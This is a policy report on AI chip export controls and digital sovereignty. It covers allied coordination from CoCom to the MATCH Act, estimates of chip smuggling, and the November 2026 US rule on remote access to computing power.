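The European Union has the largest of the programmes that Chatham House names. When the European Commission announced its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, it hoped to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Five gigafactories filled with B300s would provide roughly the computing power that OpenAI alone had in 2025. Nearly all of the chips would have to come from American designers and Taiwanese factories.

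Brazil's AI plan, announced in 2024, totals 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over several years, which is half a percent of what the world is spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. According to Chatham House, the plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Brazil has to import its advanced chips, and since November many of those imports have needed an American licence.

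Oman is planning data centres that would draw several gigawatts. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so each gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. Oman can supply the energy, the undersea cables and what its delegate in Geneva called political neutrality, but it would have to import the chips.

None of these programmes comes close to self-supply. Brazil's ambassador for technology, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, told the Dialogue that perhaps two countries could master every layer of AI. For the others, he defined digital sovereignty as gradually reducing dependence by concentrating on the most critical layers, finding several suppliers and building their own alternatives where they have an advantage.

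### What a domestic data centre changes

A country that fills its own data centre with imported chips still depends on foreign suppliers, but a cutoff takes much longer to hurt it. The table compares four ways of running a model.

| Arrangement | What a foreign government could stop | When users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, used over the network | Access to the model | At once |
| Open-weight model on a foreign cloud | Access to the chips | At once, though the weights can move to another cloud |
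| Open-weight model on imported chips at home | New chips, spare parts and software support | Over a few years, as the chips fail or go out of date |
| Open-weight model on chips made at home | Chipmaking machines, design software and materials | Later still, as factories wear out or fall behind |

A few years is long enough to find another supplier or settle the dispute. But the delay would disappear if manufacturers adopted the chips Belfield describes, which stop working without a renewed digital licence. The owner of a domestic data centre would then be as exposed to a cutoff as a cloud customer. Governments that want chips for independence therefore have good reason to resist the controls that would make a safety agreement easier to enforce.

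Running a model domestically can be cheap on a small scale. The eight H200 chips needed for a model with a trillion weights would cost about $240,000, not counting servers and electricity. Almost any government could afford that for its tax office or hospitals. Serving a whole population is harder, and so is finding the engineers. Egypt has released an open Arabic model called Karnak and uses it for a legal assistant, a language tutor and healthcare tools. Yet Egypt's delegate warned in Geneva that an open model without local infrastructure or skills only moves the barrier "from cost to capability".

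### Bargaining with a fallback

Even a poor alternative limits what a supplier can demand. Suppose a foreign AI service is worth 10 points a year to a country, on an invented scale. With no alternative, the country would give up anything worth less than 10 to keep it. If the country could get 4 points from an open model in its own data centre, it would refuse any demand worth more than 6. If a second foreign supplier offered a service worth 8, the country would refuse any demand worth more than 2.

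A second supplier controlled by a different government therefore looks like the better protection, and it costs less than a data centre. Splitting business between Amazon and Microsoft makes a country less dependent on either company but no less exposed to the US government. Much of the appeal of Chinese open models is that they come from a supplier outside US control, which explains why China's ambassador in Geneva defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without taking sides. A country that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it, but still relies on China for the next version.

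A fallback must also save more than it costs. In the example, the domestic data centre saves the country up to 4 points in a year when the supplier exploits its dependence. If that happens one year in four, the average saving is at most 1 point a year, so the data centre is worth building only if it costs less than that. A government should therefore pay for some independence if it expects more surprises like the November rule, but it can reasonably stay dependent if it trusts Washington.

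Trading with both sides is also risky, because a country that looks for a second supplier may lose some of the first one's trust. Chinese companies rented American chips in Southeast Asia because governments there were open to customers from both countries, and Washington responded by requiring licences.

Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, told the Dialogue that dependence is inevitable and exists in every industry. She argued that a country needs to be able to manage it on its own terms, and she wanted more money for local organisations that can test AI systems. Testing requires far fewer chips than training, and a government that knows how well a cheaper model works can more easily turn down an expensive one.

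## Whether supplier states hold together

Export controls work only if every government whose firms could fill an order blocks the sale. Otherwise, the country under controls can buy from another supplier. Firms lose sales when their governments block orders, and several of these governments worry much less about China than the US government does.

### The incentive to keep selling

Suppose Chinese factories spend $6 billion a year on etching machines, half on machines from country A and half on equally good ones from country B. Each government thinks that keeping all these machines out of China would be worth $4 billion a year to its security. If both stop selling, each gives up $3 billion in sales and gains security it values at $4 billion. If only A stops, B's firms can expand and take the whole $6 billion. China still gets its machines, perhaps some months late, so A has lost $3 billion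 and neither country is safer.

B would rather have $6 billion in sales than $4 billion in security, so it has good reason to keep selling while A stops. A can predict this, so it will probably keep selling too. The example counts a dollar of sales as a dollar of benefit, although the profit would be smaller. If each government valued the security at more than $6 billion, neither would want to undercut the other, but each would still sell if it expected the other to. They would then mainly need reassurance, which a common starting date and access to each other's licences might provide.

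As the sole supplier of EUV machines, the Netherlands needn't guess what Japan will do, because no other country can take an order it blocks. However, the Dutch bear the whole cost of a control that also benefits their allies. If the sales were worth $6 billion to them and they valued the security gained by blocking the sales at only $2 billion, they would sell. If the United States valued that security at $8 billion, the two countries together would gain $10 billion by blocking the sales and lose only $6 billion. The United States could then persuade the Dutch to block them by paying a little over $4 billion, or by threatening them with a loss of more than that.

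Washington has relied mostly on pressure to get allies to cooperate. In 2019 it pushed the Dutch government into blocking ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allies if it wants them to keep cooperating.

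ASML's monopoly is also limited to EUV. Chinese factories rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japan's Nikon makes advanced versions of those too. A ban on DUV sales therefore needs Japanese cooperation, although other companies would struggle to maintain the machines ASML has already sold.

### CoCom

The United States and its allies faced the same problem in the Cold War. In 1949 they set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods. They never turned the arrangement into a treaty, partly because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. CoCom grew to 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO, before they disbanded it in 1994.

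Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, compare CoCom with today's controls on China. Their study in the Texas National Security Review draws on histories of the period, declassified intelligence reports and conversations with officials and executives. One condition for cooperation is as good now as it was then, since the United States and its closest allies again hold most of the technology. Three others are worse:

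- **Threat.** The Soviet Union was a constant and nearby danger to most CoCom members. China does not directly threaten the Netherlands or Germany, while South Korea and Taiwan fear antagonising it.
- **Trade.** The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
- **Organisation.** CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once. Washington now negotiates with governments one by one, and they act months apart.

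Lind and Mastanduno reason that if CoCom struggled under better conditions, the controls on China are likely to struggle more. They draw three lessons from CoCom's history.

Control lists grow because almost any advanced civilian technology has some military use, presidents turn to export controls in every crisis, and no politician wants to look weak. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in shops. Biden's officials promised to control only "a small yard" of technologies, but they extended licensing to 43 more countries in October 2023, and in December 2024 they added 24 types of chipmaking equipment as well as high-bandwidth memory. As the list grows, each ally loses more sales, and the later additions usually matter less to its security than the first items did, so it is more tempted to sell what the list restricts.

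The second lesson is that restricted goods still get through. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. CoCom's members also weakened the controls themselves by granting thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved their missile guidance. When the United States asked for more exceptions, its partners did too.

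The best-known leak is the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new, quieter propellers, which made them much harder for NATO to track. Investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines for a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were supplying similar equipment. Its refusal was losing it business without keeping the technology from the Soviets, just as country A's would in the example.

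The third lesson is that allies quarrel. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Washington, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts, and the sanctions had little effect on the Soviet Union.

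It is much harder to say how far CoCom held the Soviets back. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates give different leads for the 1970s, and both came from officials with a stake in the controls. Mountain's figure is also for the whole lead, not just the part that the controls added.

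Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of how badly the Soviet economy used the foreign technology it obtained. Soviet factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk trying a new process. Nobody can observe how the Soviet Union would have done with free access to Western electronics, so CoCom's history can't show whether the controls added five years to the West's lead or almost none.

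The comparison also rests on a single earlier case, and many more firms could make a milling machine than can make an EUV machine, so the suppliers that matter most today may have less reason to fear being undercut. According to the same paper, CoCom clearly failed if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from remaining a military rival for decades. Amodei's argument for withholding chips requires only a few years' delay, and by that standard a control body could succeed despite leaks and quarrels. CoCom is better evidence of how allies behave than of how long their controls can delay a rival.

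### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot do the work

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 as CoCom's successor, has 42 members. They keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and tell one another about some of their exports, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. A member could approve the sale of an EUV machine to China without breaking any obligation, even though these machines are on the list.

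The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement were thinking mostly of states such as North Korea and Iran, not a great-power rival, and they admitted Russia. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates to the control list and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence since its relations with the West collapsed. China is not a member, which matters because the members have not agreed to restrict exports to it the way CoCom's members did with the Soviet Union.

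Some American specialists therefore want a new body. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed "CoCom's daughter", in which like-minded democracies would jointly control exports to China, Russia and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. They think a formal body would force governments to choose publicly between the United States and their largest trading partner, and that South Korea, for one, might decline to join. Washington would then have to threaten the countries that stayed out.

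Their own evidence also provides a good argument for a body whose decisions take effect everywhere on the same day. When the United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022, its partners had not yet acted, and Chinese firms stockpiled lithography machines in the meantime. Such a body would have closed that gap.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

The Netherlands and Japan have moved towards American policy in several steps while insisting that their decisions were their own. In late January 2023 they reached a deal with the United States on chipmaking equipment. Together, the three countries had been supplying more than 60 percent of China's chipmaking equipment, according to DIGITIMES.

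On 23 July 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, covering steps from cleaning wafers to testing chips. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) traces the change to talks with the United States and the Netherlands. But the rules apply to all destinations rather than singling out China, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out, and the Japanese government denied that it was aligning itself with the United States. The rules are also looser in that a buyer can send a machine licensed for one country on to another without a second Japanese licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*.

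The Dutch issued their first DUV controls on 30 June 2023, starting with ASML's more advanced immersion machines. That October the United States restricted two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on its own authority because they contained some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled with licence applications to both governments. The Netherlands ended the overlap in September 2024 by adopting the American wording and taking over the licensing (tportal, *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, citing Reuters). This kept the restriction Washington wanted but returned the decision on each sale to the Dutch government.

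In April 2025, the Netherlands began to require licences for some measuring and inspection equipment, in line with the latest American rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. Japan added controls on more than a dozen chip-related items the same month.

South Korea has not passed comparable controls, but its companies comply with American ones. Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC all have factories in China, and until the end of 2025 exemptions let them bring in American tools freely. They now need American licences. TSMC's lasts a year, according to Reuters' *Washington Grants TSMC Annual Approval for U.S. Chipmaking Tool Shipments to China* (2026), so the US government can change the terms at each renewal.

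The largest remaining difference between the allies' export controls is over maintenance. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even when their governments would no longer let them sell the same machine. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap. The gap matters because more than 300 ASML machines are running in China. Chinese engineers have used DUV machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times, though at higher cost and with more defects.

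### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026 and now before Congress, would use a threat to allies to close the gap. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China and block servicing and spare parts for five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC. Allies would get 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to their machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate version allows up to 90 days more.

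In the example with countries A and B, this amounts to a penalty on B for selling. If the penalty costs B more than the $2 billion it would gain by undercutting A, B should stop. The bill's sponsors also want fair competition, since American toolmakers lose work in China that their Dutch and Japanese rivals can keep.

The Dutch government rejects the bill, and its foreign ministry told Politico that such extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Dutch were focused on making sure the bill did not pass. Germany has objected too. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) cites an analysis from the Center for European Policy Analysis that describes Russia, not China, as Europe's main security problem. If that is right, European governments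 place little value on keeping machines out of China, and Washington must use larger payments or threats to secure their cooperation.

The Dutch also have a lot of money at stake. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would be €4.6–4.9 billion of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. The usual estimate of the service income at risk is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen presumably expects to lose machine sales as well.

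However, the cost to ASML is falling. Zhang reports that the company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. The share at Japan's Tokyo Electron fell from 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 27 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nikkei figures in Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*. Nikkei attributed the decline in Japanese toolmakers' Chinese sales to Beijing's promotion of domestic suppliers. As Chinese factories replace foreign machines with domestic ones, allied governments lose less by blocking sales, but blocking them also has less effect on China.

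Restrictions on maintenance may stay effective longer than restrictions on sales. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new ones would hardly affect them at first. Without ASML's maintenance, the proportion of working chips at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. Critics of the bill reply that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and learn to maintain or copy them, and Dassen says the restrictions would speed up the development of Chinese rivals.

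Using the foreign direct product rule this way also gives allied companies a reason to stop buying American parts. American controls on satellite technology led foreign manufacturers to design American components out of their products, and American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Replacing every American component in a lithography machine would be much harder, so the threat should work for at least some years.

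China can also punish the suppliers. Mint's *Xi Is Testing Japan’s Ties With Trump by Escalating Trade Battle* reported that in January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan for military use and threatened tighter controls on rare earths. That dispute was about the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, not chips, but a government considering new equipment controls would have to expect similar treatment. China has also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If the bill passes, ASML may have to choose which country's law to violate.

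The United States has weakened its case by letting Nvidia sell H200s to China. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complains that the United States wants to block sales of European machines to China while some American firms sell AI chips there. American officials can answer that a machine lets China make chips for years, whereas a chip is soon out of date. But an ally that gives up sales while the United States collects 25 percent of Nvidia's sales to China is in country A's position. In late November, the bill's supporters still expected Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill.

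### Singapore and the Emirates in November 2026

Buyers of chips have less power to resist than the Dutch. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the day before Washington announced the rule requiring licences for chips sent to Singapore. American officials see a higher-than-normal risk that chips in Singapore will be diverted to China, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

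Two other signatories, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, were affected. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also introduced a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved entities. Singapore's exception is for companies with American headquarters, so Emirati companies could do better than Singaporean ones if Washington approves enough of them. Factories that make advanced chips now need a licence to deliver them unless the designer has one of two recognised statuses, and companies based in Israel are ineligible for one of the two.

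Singapore's response was mild. Its ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the measure carefully and talking to Washington about "trusted access", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, sees the United States as increasingly willing to act alone, even at its partners' expense. He also points out that Washington was worried about a real security problem and was not trying to extract money or favours from Singapore.

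The declaration did not guarantee anyone chips, so the timing does not show that the United States broke a promise. But buyers join an American-led group in large part because they hope for reliable access. If signing does not protect a country from new restrictions, other governments have less reason to make sacrifices for the group. That includes the Netherlands, which has far more to withhold than Singapore.

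### A simulated coalition

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate how the parties might work together. They set up 13 agents to play actors affected by the American controls of October 2022, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and AI developers, TSMC, the European Union, India and the foreign toolmakers. Each agent was a language model given a file on its actor's past behaviour and interests. It first chose a move to make alone, then proposed joint projects that the others could accept, reject or amend.

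Over six rounds the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. The agents for the toolmakers, TSMC, the EU and India sided with the American group, and one of the resulting projects was an allied pact on supply. In a separate debate, these agents had argued for looser controls, as had the agents for American and Chinese chip companies. When the researchers required every agent to include a rival in its proposals, 37 of 72 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. The agents then bargained over older chips and a mutually verified class of less powerful ones, but did not trade away the most advanced technology.

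This is very weak evidence that real supplier states would hold together. The 77 coalitions came from the same 13 agents in one scenario, so they are not 77 independent tests. The language models had probably read about the alliances that formed after 2022 and may have repeated them. Le and colleagues attribute the contrast between zero and 37 to the instructions they gave, and do not present it as a discovery about politics.

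The result is even less useful for judging whether supplier states hold together, because the study appears to represent the Dutch, Japanese and Korean toolmakers with a single agent. If so, the simulation could not show ASML taking an order that Nikon had refused. A better test would give each supplier its own agent and its own sales to lose, and check whether the simulation reproduced known cases such as Toshiba's decision to follow the French.

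## Whether controls can follow the chips and their users

Even if every supplier state refused every order from China, Nvidia's chips would still go to data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and many other places, and Chinese companies could end up using some of them. This could happen through diversion, in which someone moves a controlled chip to a user or country not permitted to have it, or through remote access, in which the chip stays where it is and a company abroad uses it over a network. American law has long forbidden diversion, but its position on remote access was unclear until November 2026. The two also differ in how well anyone can measure or stop them.

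### How many chips get through

Nobody can count diverted chips directly, so researchers have to judge how many cases have gone undetected. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000.

The two ends of that range would call for very different policies. The low figure is about the size of one large cluster from 2022, since OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT on around 10,000 AI processors (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). The middle figure is more than the 100,000 processors in the biggest clusters that companies were building in early 2025, though smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers. It is also about a sixth of the 880,000 chips that the US government approved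 for China in six months.

In a separate case, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain from TSMC more than 2 million chips that Huawei had designed. This figure is hard to convert into computing power, so it can't be compared directly with the number of smuggled Nvidia chips, though it sounds far larger. If it counts single dies, they would make at most a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, because each contains two.

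Remote access to rented compute may now matter more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress projects that rented compute could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If China's compute from all other sources doubled during 2027, rented compute would have to triple to reach that share.

Both halves of that calculation are uncertain. The share would fall if Huawei supplied more chips, even if Chinese companies rented just as much abroad, and it could also fall if the November rule reduced the renting. Trade figures suggest that the renting is substantial. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as Chinese demand collapsed. But import figures don't show which chips serve Chinese companies and which serve American or local ones.

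Access to rented chips is also easier to cut off than access to diverted ones, because rented chips sit in a known building and their owner can end the contract. A diverted chip is beyond US control for its working life. If a third of China's compute came from foreign data centres, that would be a large gap in the controls, but Washington could cut off that compute, provided American law covered the rentals.

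### The rule of 19 November 2026

In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. It did not say whether the ban covered chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company only rented. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that selling computing power was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

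BIS then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. In May, BIS (2026) said in guidance that, "until further notice", it did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using the chips they had.

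The notice came six months later, when BIS released an interim final rule on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November. An interim final rule applies without waiting for public comments, which in this case can be submitted until 19 January 2027.

Its central provision requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 states under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese. Officials decide applications case by case.

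The licence requirement also applies when someone else does the work for a restricted company. If a permitted customer rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company, the supplier needs a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

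A supplier can't plead ignorance after avoiding awkward questions, because American export law treats awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable as knowledge of it. The supplier is expected to obtain details of how the data centre screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. A supplier may therefore be unable to tell an honest data centre with poor records from a dishonest one.

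The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres. Sites are linked if they share work and copy data as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies exceed the limit together, although neither does alone.

The control also continues after the sale. A data centre that starts with local customers but later gives Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power needs a licence of its own, even if it did not help import the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn their customers about this requirement.

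Data centres that were already providing this much have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. That threat is strongest against an operator that wants to expand. An operator that already has enough chips would be affected only when they became outdated.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", provided someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The definition, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), covers tools used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese video app could therefore rent chips to choose a viewer's next clip but not to generate it. The same chips can do both jobs, so BIS has to check whether the report is accurate.

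A second licence, meant to prevent diversion, is required for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The reports list the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date.

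WilmerHale points out that the exemption for American companies doesn't cover the data-centre licence. The table applies both licences to a shipment of 1,000 H100s, enough to exceed the limit if restricted companies use them all.

| Owner and location of the data centre | Customers | Destination licence? | Data-centre licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian | Yes | No |
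| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| French company in France | Chinese | No | Yes |

The rule's stricter terms for chip factories address the third way to get computing power, which is to design a chip and have a foreign factory make it, as Huawei allegedly did through TSMC.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

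The limit on computing power for restricted companies is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The formula is the one from the earlier chip controls. For an H100, which can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, it gives

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just below the limit of 12,000,000 and 758 exceed it. News reports round this to 750. The number is the same for the H200. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would also exceed the limit. Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so four racks would exceed it and three would not.

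Frontier training runs use far more than 758 chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra. At the sustained speed used earlier, 758 H100s would need a little over two years to repeat GPT-4's training run and more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

However, 757 H200s could hold 94 copies of a model with a trillion weights, and researchers could use them to test new methods on smaller models. A low limit therefore makes sense if Washington wants to restrict Chinese companies' use of AI in general. To restrict only frontier training, it could have set the limit ten times higher and still covered every cluster used for that purpose.

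WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice that amount a year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,000 H100s. The new threshold corresponds to about 1 megawatt, so exporters must now look closely at much smaller customers.

The limit will also allow fewer chips as they improve, because fewer of them will add up to 12 million TPP. Better algorithms will loosen the limit, as they do any fixed threshold, by letting users do more with the same computing power.

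### The Megaspeed case

American policymakers suspect Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, of helping China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Policymakers are also looking into possible ties between Megaspeed and the Chinese government, and both claims are unproven.

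At the earlier assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips, nearly three times the middle estimate for all smuggling into China in 2024. The real number is probably lower because newer chips cost more. Even so, if only 5 percent of 400,000 chips had gone to China, that would be 20,000 chips, so one customer can greatly change any national estimate.

The suspicions could involve three different breaches, and each needs different evidence:

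- If chips left for China, investigators would have to show that they were missing from the data centres or find them in China.
- If the chips stayed put and Chinese companies rented them, investigators would need the customer contracts. Before November, lawyers could reasonably have advised that the renting was legal.
- If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, the company would have needed a licence for its most advanced chips wherever it installed them. Ownership records would settle that.

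No single body has all of this evidence. Nvidia has the sales records, the data centres have the contracts, and the governments of the countries where the chips are located have the customs declarations.

The US government reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its export blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A listing would let officials restrict future sales to the company based on risk, without first proving what had happened to a particular chip, but it would not recover chips that Megaspeed already had.

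American agencies also disagreed over remote access. BIS's announcement of the November rule (*News and Updates*, 2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. BIS now has to enforce it, though it reverses BIS's own earlier advice.

Under that rule, Nvidia would have to find out who was using a foreign customer's data centres and who owned those users. This should help with careless customers. But a dishonest customer could supply convincing false records, and Nvidia might then lack the "knowledge" that makes a licence necessary. The customer would still be breaking the law, but someone would have to discover the deception.

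BIS has punished large companies, though often years after the violations. In February 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. In June, the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty for $72 million of sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, which the company had itself reported.

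The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 50 cents on each dollar of illegal sales. If the penalty is two dollars for each dollar of sales, the seller loses money on average only if the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. If the penalty is half the value of the goods, as it was for Bosch, even a seller certain to be caught would break even. Criminal charges and the loss of future supplies add to the deterrent, especially for companies as large as these. A small trading company has less to lose and may no longer exist by the time it is penalized.

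### What host states can see

BIS has no power to search a data centre in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government can search one and compel companies to hand over their records. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Inspectors could compare those two figures. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s need about 14 megawatts. If a data centre had declared that many but drew only 7 megawatts, its power use would account for only half of them. The owner might have an innocent explanation, such as chips still in their boxes, so someone would have to visit to check. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would add location checks to the chips themselves.

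However, power use cannot show who a data centre's customers are, because the centre uses the same electricity whether its chips are working for a Chinese company or a Malaysian bank. Malaysia's requirement is therefore likely to be more effective against diversion than against remote access, unless data centres must also disclose their customers and those customers' owners.

The November rule gives host states a reason to cooperate. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five added countries, it will consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List.

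A country trusted to host AI chips can gain easier access to them. In July 2026 BIS approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but also its military partnership with the United States and its promise to invest in American AI infrastructure. A country with good customs controls but much less money might not get the same terms.

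Host states also stand to lose business, because Chinese companies pay to use their data centres. But the data centres need American chips to attract these customers, so a government that protected this business could lose its chip supply. The United States has strong leverage here as long as Chinese chips are a poor substitute.

### Cost, legal authority and staffing

Some of the burden of complying with the rule falls on companies with no connection to China. A Malaysian data centre with only local customers must still collect enough information to satisfy its supplier. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centre operators, suppliers and financiers to check for restricted ownership.

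In the US government's defence, the new rule formally removes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing, including its control on model weights. The government said when announcing the rule that it still wants other countries to adopt American technology. This defence is more convincing for France than for Brazil and the four other countries that now need licences.

The objection to BIS's legal authority is harder to answer. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to control remote access. Congress hasn't passed one, and BIS has acted anyway. The requirement that exporters get a licence before shipping chips looks fairly secure because it regulates exports, but the requirement that a foreign company get a licence to keep renting out chips it already owns is more open to challenge.

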